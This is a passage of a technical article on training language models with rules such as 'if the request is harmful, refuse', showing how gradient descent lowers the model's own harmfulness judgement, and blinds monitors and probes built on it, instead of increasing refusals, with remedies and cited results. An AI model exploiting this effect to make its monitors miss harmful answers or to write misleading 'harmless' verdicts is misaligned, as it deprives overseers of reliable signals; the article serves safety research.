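| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Moderate penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
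| Strong penalty early, then none | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty and 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The direction changed most in the first epoch, which explains why an early penalty worked better than a moderate one applied throughout training. A strong penalty throughout training protected the models further but reduced their accuracy on the reasoning problems. With the early penalty and the safety examples, accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the protection came from the safety examples, which lowered the success rate on Llama 2 to 35.3% without any penalty. The experiment shows that developers can hold a projection steady with a modest loss of reasoning accuracy, but it is unclear how much this would help a detached rule, because the experiment measured refusal rather than the accuracy of a harmfulness detector.

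Hossain and colleagues instead compared activations with those of a frozen copy on labelled prompts, giving some directions more weight than others. Granite Guardian's refusals recovered to 75%, or 15 of the 20 prompts. The researchers kept the copy in the computer's main memory and moved it to the graphics processor only to calculate the penalty, which saves graphics memory but still requires the extra computation.

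### Measuring drift

A developer can measure drift with a set of labelled requests that stays out of training:

1. Before training with the rule, compute the premise logit for every request in the set and save it, along with a copy of the detector's weights.
2. At each checkpoint, run the new trunk on the same requests with the saved weights.
3. Report the average change in the logit separately for harmful and harmless requests.
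4. Count the requests that have crossed the cut-off in each direction, and report the AUC.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) follows much the same procedure for probes of a model's beliefs. It fits the probes on the unmodified model, checks them on held-out data (AUC of 0.947 and 0.966 for two models), then freezes them and scores them on each fine-tuned version. If the detector is also being trained, the developer should run the live detector on the set as well, because the rule uses its scores.

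Changes in *a* are easier to see in logits when *a* is close to 0 or 1. The logit change that lowers *a* from 0.99 to 0.97 would lower it from 0.60 to 0.33 for another request. Averaging the logit changes separately for harmful and harmless requests helps identify the right repair. If both averages have risen by 0.9, the detector ranks requests as well as before and only needs a new threshold. If the average has fallen for harmful requests and risen for harmless ones, the detector is getting worse at telling them apart and needs refitting.

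Measuring how far the activations have moved cannot replace these counts. Tsatsos found no clear relation between the angle of rotation and the change in AUC. In one guard model that Hossain and colleagues tested, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly while refusals fell from 35% to 5%. A larger set also makes the counts more precise. If a detector's true detection rate for harmful requests is 80%, the standard error is 9 percentage points with a sample of 20 and below 2 with a sample of 500.

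Drift on the labelled set may not come from the rule, since every other loss that trains the trunk can cause it too. To estimate the rule's share, the developer can repeat the run with a second stop-gradient at the refusal head's input, so that the rule trains the head but not the trunk, and measure how much the drift changes. The developer can also predict the rule's effect on a labelled request by taking the dot product of the gradient of that request's premise logit and the gradient of the rule loss on a training batch. If the product is positive, the next small gradient descent step on the rule loss will lower the request's harmfulness score, and if it is negative, the step will raise it.

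## Keeping a trainable premise from collapsing

Developers who want to keep the corrections that a stop-gradient discards can leave the premise trainable and change the loss so that lowering *a* everywhere no longer reduces it. The dual variables in the digit experiments were one attempt. Other methods add labels, weaken the most damaging updates, divide the loss by the premise values, or hold the average premise above a minimum.

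### Labels on the premise

If annotators have marked a premise as true, the usual classification loss for that example is −ln *a*. It is 0 at *a* = 1 and grows without limit as *a* approaches 0. With a rule weight of λ, the two losses add up to

−ln *a* + λ*au*.

The derivative with respect to *a* is −1/*a* + λ*u*. If λ*u* is at most 1, descent raises *a* all the way to 1. If λ*u* is larger, the two pushes cancel at

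*a* = 1/(λ*u*).

With λ = 10 and *u* = 0.95, the balance is at 0.105, so the network gives the premise that score even though the premise is labeled true.

The label prevents the premise from collapsing completely, so the consequent keeps learning. The consequent update has strength λ*a*, which equals 1/*u* at the balance and so never drops below 1. As *u* shrinks, the premise recovers to a balance of 0.2 at *u* = 0.5, 0.5 at *u* = 0.2, and 1 once *u* reaches 0.1. If the consequent has a sigmoid output and the premise stays at the balance, *c* rises from 0.05 to 0.8 in roughly 25 steps of size 1. Without the label, training from a similar start took millions of steps to make visible progress.

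This recovery happens only if the consequent can improve. If helpfulness training prevents the refusal model from refusing some kind of harmful request, so that *u* stays at 0.95, the harmfulness score stays at 0.105 no matter how long training lasts.

A rule weight of 1 or less removes the problem for the product loss, because *u* is never above 1. The logarithmic loss has no such safe weight. It balances at *a* = 1/(*u*(1 + λ)) whenever that value is below 1, so at *u* = 0.95 a weight of 1 still pulls the premise down to 0.53. A weight of 10, which van Krieken and colleagues used with the logarithmic loss in their 2020 digit experiments, would pull it down to 0.096. Their rules applied to unlabelled images, so this doesn't describe their runs, but it shows that an ordinary rule weight can override a label.

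Scarce labels weaken the protection further. Suppose all harmful requests of one kind get the same *a* and *u*, annotators have labelled a tenth of them, and the program averages both losses over all these requests, labelled or not. The label loss then counts for a tenth as much, and the balance drops from 0.105 to about 0.01. Averaging the label loss over only the labelled requests restores the original balance.

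### Weaker substitutes for labels

Sometimes developers can label a whole sequence more cheaply than its parts. In the grid games of Andreoni and colleagues, a label records whether the agent eventually reached the goal. If *p*ₜ is the degree to which the network places the agent at the goal at step *t*, the product version of "eventually" has truth value

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If the network recognises no agent anywhere, this equals 0 and the label loss for a successful game is infinite, so the label rules out a premise that is false everywhere. However, a single step with *p*ₜ = 1 fully satisfies the label, so the network could recognise the agent at the goal and miss it in every other cell. Andreoni and colleagues used these labels in all their runs, yet the network still got stuck when they removed the stop-gradient.

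They also added an entropy term, which rewards uncertain outputs. For a premise, the entropy is

*H*(*a*) = −*a* ln *a* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*),

which is largest at *a* = 0.5. If the loss is *au* − β*H*(*a*), the premise settles where its logit equals −*u*/β. At *u* = 0.95 this gives *a* = 0.28 for β = 1, but only 0.02 for β = 0.25. Andreoni and colleagues reduced the weight steadily to zero over the first half of training, so in a rule with a live premise the term would only delay the collapse. That may be enough if the consequent improves in the meantime. The term needs no labels, but for the same reason it pulls false premises up towards 0.5 as readily as it holds true ones there.

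### Implication bias

He and colleagues looked for the problem in the implication formula itself. They call a loss *implication biased* if, for every premise value *a* in some small range just above 0, at least one conclusion value *c* makes ∂*I*/∂*a* negative, where *I* is the rule's degree of truth. The Reichenbach formula meets this condition because its derivative is negative for every *c* below 1.

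Their theorem states that a loss is implication biased if, for some value of *c* close to 0, its implication becomes less true as *a* rises. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, but it helps show how common the bias is. He and colleagues check that it covers several standard formulas, including Łukasiewicz and Kleene-Dienes (which they list under the name Gödel). The proof requires *I* to have a strictly negative slope in *a*. It therefore does not cover the Gödel formula from the first section, whose truth value drops in a single jump and whose derivative with respect to *a* is zero everywhere else.

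The definition concerns only the sign of the derivative when *a* is small. It doesn't cover the size of the derivative or what happens to premises with high scores, such as true premises that the network recognises.

### The reduced-bias loss

He and colleagues don't replace the implication. They change how the program combines the losses of different examples, on the reasoning that an example with a low loss probably has little to do with the rule. If ℓ is one example's loss and ε a small cut-off, they propose three versions:

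- **Hinge** averages only the losses of at least ε and ignores the rest.
- **Squared** averages ℓ², whose gradient is 2ℓ times the gradient of ℓ.
- **Squared and hinge** uses ℓ² below the cut-off and ℓ above it.

Van Krieken and colleagues had already proposed a different way to weaken the same updates, the *sigmoidal implication*. It passes the rule's truth value through a stretched sigmoid:

*I*ₛ = [(1 + e^(*s*/2)) · σ(*s*·*I* − *s*/2) − 1] / (e^(*s*/2) − 1).

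*s* sets how steep the curve is, and the other constants keep the result at 0 when *I* = 0 and at 1 when *I* = 1. For *s* = 9, the curve multiplies both of the implication's derivatives by about 2.3 when *I* = 0.5, but by only 0.1 when *I* is 0 or 1.

The table shows how strongly each method pushes the premise down on three examples, before averaging. The figures use the product *au* as the basic loss and ε = 0.1 so that they are comparable.

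| Example | Product | Squared | Hinge | Sigmoidal, *s* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.05, *c* = 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |
| *a* = 0.8, *c* = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| *a* = 0.99, *c* = 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.90 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

The first row could be the homework question from earlier, and all three alternatives greatly reduce the pressure on the premise there. In the last row, where the network breaks the rule with near certainty, the sigmoidal version produces almost no correction. Van Krieken and colleagues trained this version with the logarithm, which strengthens the correction again when the rule's truth value is low.

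These methods do little to protect a true premise that the rule is lowering directly. Each multiplies the premise and consequent updates by the same factor, so the ratio between them on a single example does not change. (Giving consequent updates a quarter of the total weight, as in the 2019 photograph study, does change that ratio.) Under direct adjustment with the squared loss, the run that starts at *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2 therefore still ends with *a* = 0. With the hinge, training stops once the loss falls below the cut-off, which leaves *a* at 0.18 for ε = 0.1 and at 0.002 for ε = 0.001. The squared and sigmoidal versions also remain implication biased under He and colleagues' definition, as they show for the sigmoidal one.

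The first row of the table could also describe a harmful request whose premise has already collapsed. Its loss is just as low, so the hinge excludes it, and the rule never trains the model to refuse it. He and colleagues acknowledge that telling irrelevant examples apart from others remains an open problem for their method.

### Results with the reduced-bias loss

He and colleagues' main test used addition equations made of four images, such as 1 + 5 = 06. The network had to classify each image, and 100 rules stated which result follows from which two digits. In the hardest version, the ten digits were represented by the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table gives accuracy over five runs:

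| Labelled images per class | Ordinary fuzzy loss | Semantic Loss | Squared | Squared and hinge | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18.9% | 72.7% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 85.5% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 67.9% | 85.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% |

The gain over the ordinary loss is very large, and the task suits the method. For any equation, only one of the 100 rules has a true premise, so nearly all the pressure on the premises comes from rules that don't apply. The premises are also the classes the network has to recognise, so a collapse would lower the accuracy.

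The comparison with Semantic Loss is less secure. He and colleagues tried six rule weights for it, and the largest, 0.5, worked best, so a larger weight might have done better. On these photographs, the squared version matched the hinge and beat the mixed version, although they write that it performs worse than both. A hard cut-off therefore doesn't seem necessary, at least here. When they varied the cut-off, ε, on handwritten digits with 40% of the rules missing, accuracy dropped once ε was as low as 0.001 and declined only slightly at higher values.

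A second task used CIFAR-100 with rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish". With ten labelled images per class, the network reached 45.2% accuracy without rules, 44.5% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and 45.6% with the hinge. With one label per class, accuracy was 23.0% without rules and 23.6% with the best reduced-bias version. Knowing that an image shows a fish doesn't identify the kind of fish, so these rules provided much less information than the sums. The method avoided the drop in accuracy seen with the ordinary loss, but its gains over training without rules were small.

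The sigmoidal implication had a similarly modest effect in van Krieken and colleagues' digit experiments. With *s* = 9 it reached 97.3%, 0.4 points more than the plain Reichenbach formula.

He and colleagues also tested Clark's completion, which adds converse rules, and found that it stopped helping as they removed rules, because the converse of an incomplete set of rules can be false. For example, if the rules for 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 are present but the one for 6 + 1 is missing, completion adds the false claim that a result of 07 can't come from 6 + 1.

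### Conditional satisfaction

The ordinary rule loss falls if every premise value is halved. One can remove this reward by dividing the summed rule loss by the summed premise values:

*R* = Σ *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / Σ *a*ᵢ.

This is the average shortfall, weighted by how strongly the network believes each premise. Halving every *a* halves both sums and leaves *R* unchanged. The derivative with respect to one premise is

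∂*R*/∂*a*ⱼ = (*u*ⱼ − *R*) / Σ *a*ᵢ.

Descent therefore lowers the premise on examples whose shortfall is above the weighted average and raises it on those below. Take three harmful requests with shortfalls of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, all with *a* = 0.8. The average is 0.4, and one step of size 1 has these effects:

| Shortfall *u* | *u* − *R* | Derivative | *a* after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.59 |
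| 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.125 | 0.93 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.083 | 0.88 |

The premise values still total 2.4, and the model responds to every request as before, but *R* has fallen from 0.40 to 0.33 because the request the model handles worst now has less weight.

If the shortfalls stay fixed, the first premise keeps falling. Suppose the other two rise to 1 in the meantime. Once the first drops below 0.14, the weighted average is less than 0.2, and the third request's premise starts to fall too. The lowest possible value of *R* is 0.1, which the network reaches when only the easiest request's premise is above 0. In practice the consequents improve at the same time, with strength *a*ⱼ/Σ *a*ᵢ, so the outcome depends on whether the model learns to refuse the first request before its premise gets close to 0.

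Conditional satisfaction works best when all the shortfalls are similar. In Takemura and Inoue's digit task, the rule applied only to unlabelled 6s, and the classifier began with *c* near zero on all of them. Every *u* would then be close to the average, so the loss would barely raise or lower the premises. None of the systems in that comparison used such a loss, so this is a prediction.

False premises cause a different problem. If the refusal model wrongly refuses the question about killing a Python process, the shortfall on that question is near 0, well below average. Descent then raises the question's harmfulness score, as if the needless refusal were evidence that the request was harmful.

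If a batch contains one example, *R* is just *u*, so the premise gets no gradient and the consequent is trained at full strength even if *a* is 0.01. *R* is undefined when every *a* is 0. Adding a small constant to the denominator fixes this, but brings back the reward for lowering all the premises once their sum is small compared with that constant.

### The same ratio in classifiers that may abstain

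*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trains image classifiers to decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. One head predicts the class, and a selection head outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether to answer. The loss divides the selection-weighted prediction error by the average selection score, called coverage. This is *R* with the selection score as *a* and the prediction error as *u*.

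A classifier with a reject option is meant to skip the hardest examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students may choose five of ten questions, so it makes sense to study only the five easiest topics. On CIFAR-10, their network's error was 6.79% when it classified every image and 0.32% when it could skip 30% of them. A refusal model, however, still needs to refuse harmful requests that are hard for it to refuse.

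### Coverage requirements

The network in this scheme could still lower its error by answering almost nothing. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore set a target for coverage and penalised any shortfall from it. For a rule, the natural target is the base rate *b*, the share of examples whose premise is really true. With ā as the average premise value, the penalty is

κ · max(0, *b* − ā)².

If developers add this penalty to the average ordinary rule loss, the derivative for each premise is proportional to *u* − 2κ(*b* − ā) while the average premise is below target. When all the shortfalls are equal, the average premise settles *u*/(2κ) below the base rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a weight of 32. At *u* = 0.95, this gives a gap of 0.015, which is small compared with their coverage targets of 70% and above. If 10% of requests are harmful, the average premise would settle at 8.5%. If only 1% are,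 the gap is larger than the base rate, and the premise collapses to 0 despite the penalty. Preventing this would take a weight above 47.5.

Meeting a required average in training doesn't guarantee the same average on new data either. A network trained to answer 70% of images answered 77.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and one trained to answer 95% answered 91.0%. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by adjusting the cut-off until the target share of a separate set of unlabelled images passed. Developers can do the same for a premise detector. With 1,000 requests, Geifman and El-Yaniv's formula puts the true share within about 4 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence. That margin is small enough for a target of 70%, but too large to be a good guide when the base rate is 10%.

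A coverage requirement depends on an estimate of the base rate. If developers label 500 random requests and find 50 harmful ones, they get an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 1.3 points. But they could also use those labels to train the detector directly, so the requirement saves work mainly when the base rate is known from another source. The requirement should apply to an average over many batches rather than to each small batch. At a base rate of 10%, about 3% of batches of 32 requests contain no harmful request, and on those batches the penalty would encourage false alarms.

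### The right average on the wrong examples

A coverage requirement sets how much premise there must be in total, but not which examples have it. Gradient descent therefore raises the premise where the shortfall is small and lowers it where the shortfall is large, as the derivative above shows.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests are harmful. The model refuses 30 of them, and it also refuses 70 harmless questions that sound alarming. If its detector gives a score of 1 to exactly the 100 requests that the model refuses and 0 to all the others, then:

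- the average premise is 10%, as required
- the conditional shortfall *R* is 0, its best possible value
- premise recall is 30%, and 70 of the 100 flags are false alarms

The rule then corrects nothing. The 70 harmful requests that the model answers have a premise of 0, so their consequent update is zero. The loss is lowest when the network meets the target with the requests from which it has least to learn.

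Geifman and El-Yaniv encountered a milder form of this problem. They found that without an extra head trained to classify every image, the network focused on part of the training set before it had learned good low-level features, and tended to overfit to the wrong subset. The extra head makes the shared layers learn from all the examples. Developers could add a similar head to a refusal model if they had correct responses for every request, but then they would have little need for the rule.

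Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, show examples of photographs that SelectiveNet rejects despite classifying them with high confidence, and others that it accepts despite low confidence. They trace this to the loss, which raises selection scores for images with low training error and lowers them for images with high error. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training error no longer identifies the difficult ones. They add to the loss the squared difference between the selection score and the probability of the predicted class, to make the two agree.

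That remedy suits a selection score, which is supposed to measure confidence. Applying it to the refusal rule would tie the harmfulness score to the model's confidence in its response, and a model can be confident when it answers a harmful request. To identify harmful requests, the premise needs a signal about the requests themselves, such as labels or a keyword match.

An average can also hide errors that are concentrated in some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a classifier abstain can widen accuracy gaps between groups even as average accuracy improves. In the example above, the 70 missed requests might mostly be in languages the model handles badly. Setting a separate minimum for each language would force some scores up in every language, provided developers know each language's base rate. Within a language, though, the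 loss would still favour the requests the model already refuses.

The remedies therefore differ most in what developers have to know before they can use them:

| Remedy | Information it needs | What it blocks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the premise | A verdict on individual examples | Complete collapse on labelled examples, and any fall if λ*u* ≤ 1 | The rule weight is high and the consequent can't improve |
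| Labels on whole sequences | One verdict per sequence | A premise that is false at every step | One correct step satisfies the label |
| Entropy term | None | Early certainty | The premise falls once the term's weight has faded |
| Reduced-bias loss | None for squaring, a cut-off for the hinge | Most pressure from examples with low premise values | The premise is true and the rule lowers it directly |
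| Sigmoidal implication | A value for *s* | Much of the same pressure | Same case, and weak correction of the clearest violations unless the loss uses a logarithm |
| Conditional satisfaction | None | The reward for lowering all premises in proportion | Some true examples are much harder than others |
| Coverage requirement | The base rate | A low average, if the penalty is heavy enough | The network flags the wrong examples |
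| Coverage requirement per group | Each example's group and each group's base rate | A low average within any group | The network flags the wrong examples within a group |

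## A language model's own harmfulness judgement as the gate on refusal

To train the rule "if the request is harmful, refuse", developers need a value for "harmful". It can come from an annotator, a separate classifier or the language model itself. Let *r* be the probability that the model refuses, and *h* the model's own judgement, between 0 and 1, that the request is harmful. Here *r* replaces the *c* of earlier sections and *h* replaces *a*, so *h* no longer means the trunk's output.

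| Source of the premise | Rule loss | Can training change the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator's label *y* | *y*(1 − *r*) | No |
| The score *g* of a frozen classifier that reads the request's text | *g*(1 − *r*) | No |
| The model's own judgement *h* | *h*(1 − *r*) | Yes |

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses the first source in reinforcement learning. A moderation service supplies the reward when a prompt counts as harmful, and a preference model rewards the response for completing the task when the prompt counts as harmless.

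Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, use a separate classifier to train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They recorded which requests a safer model refused and trained a small text classifier on those decisions. They then trained an extra head on the reasoning model to predict the classifier's refusal probability before any reasoning starts. The classifier's score is a target here, not a weight on the loss, and the model can't change the target to lower the loss. If the target is 0.95 and the head outputs 0.6, a descent step of size 1 raises the head's logit by 0.35.

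Chen and colleagues combined this with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. They tested six reasoning models on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. The share of prompts that the models failed to refuse fell from 26–67% to 3–7%. One weakness of the approach is that if the safer model answers some kind of harmful request, the classifier learns that such requests are acceptable.

Using the model's own judgement is attractive because it needs no second model and no label for each new request, and it could improve as the model gets better at understanding what people ask. Feng, Gambardella and colleagues add in *Safe Transformer* (2026) that someone can bypass or remove a safety check that is separate from the process that writes the response.

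### One step on a harmful request

Suppose the model thinks a harmful request is probably harmful (*h* = 0.6) but almost never refuses it (*r* = 0.05). The rule loss is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If separate logits produce *h* and *r*, one step of gradient descent works as follows:

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to *h* is 1 − *r* = 0.95. The slope of the sigmoid is *h*(1 − *h*) = 0.24, so the gradient on the judgement's logit is 0.95 × 0.24 = 0.228.
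2. The derivative with respect to *r* is −*h* = −0.6. The slope is *r*(1 − *r*) = 0.0475, so the gradient on the refusal's logit has size 0.0285 and a negative sign.
3. Descent lowers the judgement's logit eight times as far as it raises the refusal's.
4. The slopes apply again when the new logits change *h* and *r*. Per unit of step size, *h* falls by about 0.055 and *r* rises by about 0.0014.

In one small step, *h* falls about 40 times as much as *r* rises, which matches the general speed ratio for sigmoid outputs. With steps of size 1, *h* is below 0.5 after two steps, so a detector with that cut-off no longer flags the request. The table shows the result for the same request after 40 steps under each design.

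| Source of the premise | Premise after 40 steps | *r* after 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 0.91 |
| Frozen classifier that gives 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Frozen classifier that gives 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Own judgement, starting at 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The first update to refusal is identical whether the gate is a frozen classifier with a score of 0.6 or the model's own judgement. The difference after 40 steps comes entirely from the fall in *h*, which weakens every later update. A confident frozen classifier does almost as well as a label.

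### Which requests the classifier loses

The gradient on the judgement depends on how likely the model is to refuse. If the model refuses another harmful request with probability 0.95 and also gives it *h* = 0.6, the gradient on the judgement's logit is only 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012, a nineteenth of the gradient for the request it answers. The classifier therefore loses recall mainly on the harmful requests that the model answers.

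A filter matters most for these requests. Suppose developers use *h* to block requests before the user sees a response. The invented figures below are for 100 harmful requests, of which the model refuses 70 and answers 30. Assume that the model's responses stay the same, to isolate the effect on the classifier.

| | Before training on the gated loss | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that the classifier flags | 56 of 70 | 56 of 70 |
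| Answered requests that the classifier flags | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Recall over all harmful requests | 80% | 59% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 6 | 27 |
| Share of flagged requests that the model answers | 30% | 5% |

Recall drops by about a quarter, but more than four times as many harmful answers reach the user. Before training, the filter and the refusals failed independently, so each caught many of the requests the other missed. After training, they mostly fail on the same requests.

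The last row is a natural figure for developers to monitor, since it measures how often the model answers requests it has itself classified as harmful. Here it improves sixfold although the model refuses no additional requests. A review queue that sends staff the high-scoring conversations would have the same problem, because it would fill up with refusals and miss most of the harmful answers.

Developers reuse a model's internal state in this way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog that classifiers can save computation by reusing representations from the model they guard, for instance through linear probes on its activations. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes internal probes that use patterns already present when Claude processes a suspicious request.

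*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system in which such a linear probe screens the traffic first, and a combination of probe and external classifier forms the second stage. Tests on a fixed set of jailbreaks suggested that the two capture partly different signals. None of these accounts describes training Claude on a gated refusal loss. If developers did this and the loss lowered the probe's scores, the external classifier would still work independently, but it would never receive a harmful request that the probe scored as harmless, because the first stage would not pass it on.

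### Adding "if judged benign, comply"

Developers also want the model to answer harmless requests, so a second rule suggests itself: if the model judges a request benign, it should comply. The premise has truth value 1 − *h*, and the consequent falls short by *r*, which gives a loss of (1 − *h*)*r*. The two rules together have the loss

*h*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *h*)*r* = *h* + *r* − 2*hr*.

This is the formula given earlier for a rule and its converse. Its derivative with respect to *h* is 1 − 2*r*, so gradient descent moves the harmfulness judgement to match the model's behaviour, lowering *h* when the model refuses less than half the time and raising it when the model refuses more than half the time.

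The second rule makes the problem worse for the request with *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.05. The gradient on the judgement's logit hardly changes, at 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216, but the push towards refusal shrinks from 0.0285 to 0.2 × 0.0475 = 0.0095. As a result, *h* now falls about 115 times as fast as *r* rises. After about two steps of size 1, *h* drops below one half and the combined loss starts to train the model to answer the request.

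The opposite error occurs when the model refuses a harmless question too often. With *h* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.9, the classifier correctly rates the question as harmless, but the model usually refuses it. The derivative with respect to *h* is −0.8, so descent raises the harmfulness score about four times as fast as it lowers the refusal probability, and the classifier comes to label a harmless question harmful.

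If this process runs to the end, *h* and *r* are equal and both are close to 0 or 1. The two rules hold perfectly, but the classifier's score shows only what the model will do. It can no longer reveal the model's mistakes, because a request that the model wrongly answers also gets a low score.

Detaching *h* in both rules leaves only the derivative with respect to *r*, which is 1 − 2*h*, so training adjusts the model's conduct to follow its judgement. The model learns to answer the harmless question and to refuse the harmful request, but the training toward refusal is weak because the request's score of 0.6 is close to 0.5, where the two rules cancel.

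A related pattern occurs in written reasoning without any gated loss. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained models to prefer either safe or risky options and then instructed them to choose the opposite. In both cases, the models increasingly wrote reasoning that justified the option they had been trained to prefer.

### How separate harmfulness and refusal are

The calculation gave the judgement and the refusal separate logits. If they were the same variable in a language model, the rule loss would be *r*(1 − *r*), and gradient descent would move *r* towards 0 or 1, whichever was closer. At *r* = 0.05, the model would learn to refuse even less. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues are the best evidence that the judgement and the refusal are distinct.

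Zhao and colleagues compared activations in three chat models at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the first position resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second they resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused harmful requests at the second. Activations at the first position therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the second mainly reflect whether the model will answer or refuse.

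To test for cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could do harm. They then shifted the model's activations towards either harmfulness or refusal. On harmless requests, the shift towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the shift towards refusal generally left it at "No". Since "No" is also a typical word of refusal, the test distinguishes a change in judgement from a greater tendency to refuse.

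But the two aren't independent. When Zhao and colleagues shifted ordinary harmless requests towards harmfulness, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them. The effect was much weaker on Llama 2 and Qwen2. A higher judgement can therefore cause refusal, and this changes the calculation. Suppose that raising the judgement's logit by 1 also raises the refusal's logit by *k*. The gradient on the judgement's logit is then

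*h*(1 − *r*) · (1 − *h* − *kr*).

Gradient descent on the refusal rule still lowers the harmfulness judgement *h* whenever *k*, the strength of the link from the judgement's logit to the refusal's logit, is less than (1 − *h*)/*r*, where *r* is the probability of refusal. At *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.05, that limit is 8. With *k* = 1, a step of size 1 lowers both logits by about 0.20, and the direct update to refusal adds back only 0.03 to the refusal's logit. The step therefore makes the model less likely to refuse, with the probability falling from 0.050 to about 0.043. A link stronger than the limit would stop the step from lowering *h*, but the limit rises as *r* falls, and no link is strong enough in a model that never refuses. Nobody has measured *k* in a real model.

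Zhao and colleagues also built a filter, Latent Guard, from the activations at the end of the request. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe requests. On harmful requests that the chat models had answered, the two filters identified these shares:

| Chat model | Latent Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 | 59.3% | 37.3% |
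| Qwen2 | 54.6% | 59.4% |

For two of the three models, the model's own activations were the better guide to the requests on which its refusals had failed. Training on *h*(1 − *r*) would put this advantage at risk, because it lowers *h* most on those requests.

### A safety bit that conduct training can't change

Feng and colleagues built a language model in which an explicit judgement controls refusal, and trained it in a way that prevents premise falsification. They inserted a module halfway through a small Llama model. The module classifies the request and sets a single *safety bit*, 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, which the later layers use to generate the response.

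In the first stage of training, the researchers froze the original model and trained the module on requests labelled safe or unsafe. In the second stage, they froze the module and all the layers below it, and set the bit themselves. The model saw each request twice, once with a helpful answer and the bit at 1, and once with a refusal and the bit at 0. Only the bit indicated which response to give. Since the second stage could not change the module or its input, it could not falsify the judgement directly or cause it to drift.

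They tested the model on XSTest, whose safe prompts sound alarming:

| Setting | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |
| Bit set by the model | 32.8% | 99.5% |

The two middle rows show that the model's conduct depends strongly on the bit. The last row shows that the judgement itself is poor, since the model treats about two thirds of the safe prompts as unsafe. Conduct training could not correct this. With a live premise, a model that rightly answered those prompts would have lowered its harmfulness scores on them. Here, correcting the judgement requires better labels in the first stage.

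The protection also lasts only as long as the freezing. If someone later trained the whole model on a loss that includes the bit's own score, the network would again control the premise *h* and could satisfy the rule by changing it.

### Written verdicts under reinforcement learning

A language model can also state its judgement in words, writing "harmful" or "harmless" before it answers or refuses. Suppose developers want its conduct to match this verdict, so they give a reward of 0 when it writes "harmful" and then answers, and 1 otherwise.

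Let *p* be the probability of a harmful verdict and *q* the probability of a refusal after one. The reply earns nothing with probability *p*(1 − *q*), so the expected reward is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*).

The incentive is the same as under the gated loss. The reward rises if the model refuses more often after a harmful verdict, and also if it gives fewer harmful verdicts. Take *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.05 on a harmful request. Out of 100 sampled replies, one would expect:

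- 57 with a harmful verdict and an answer, which earn nothing
- 3 with a harmful verdict and a refusal, which earn the reward
- 40 with a harmless verdict, which earn the reward

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded replies more likely, and 40 of the 43 rewarded replies contain a harmless verdict. As before, it lowers the harmful verdict's logit by an average of 0.228 per unit of step size and raises the refusal's by 0.0285. Fine-tuning on only the rewarded replies would cause the same problem, because the share of harmless verdicts in the training data would rise from 40% to 93%.

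One remedy is to exclude the verdict's tokens (the pieces of text that make it up) from the update, so that the reward trains only the words that follow. This serves the same purpose as detaching the premise, since the average push on the verdict becomes zero and the push towards refusal stays at 0.0285. If the model reasons before its verdict, the developers have to exclude that reasoning too, or training could still favour arguments that lead to "harmless". Even then, the verdict can drift, because the same parameters produce all the tokens.

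Reinforcement learning can change the verdict even when the reward leaves it out, because training normally updates every token of a reply according to the reward for the whole reply. The verdict therefore gets credit for what comes after it. Whether this is harmful depends on what the developers reward.

### Rewarding conduct against a label

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write an assessment of a request's safety and then answer or refuse. The model gains a reward for refusing a prompt labelled harmful and loses one for refusing a prompt labelled benign, so the rule's premise, that the request is harmful, comes from the dataset's labels. The reward also covers the format of the reply and the helpfulness of answers to benign prompts, but not the content of the assessment.

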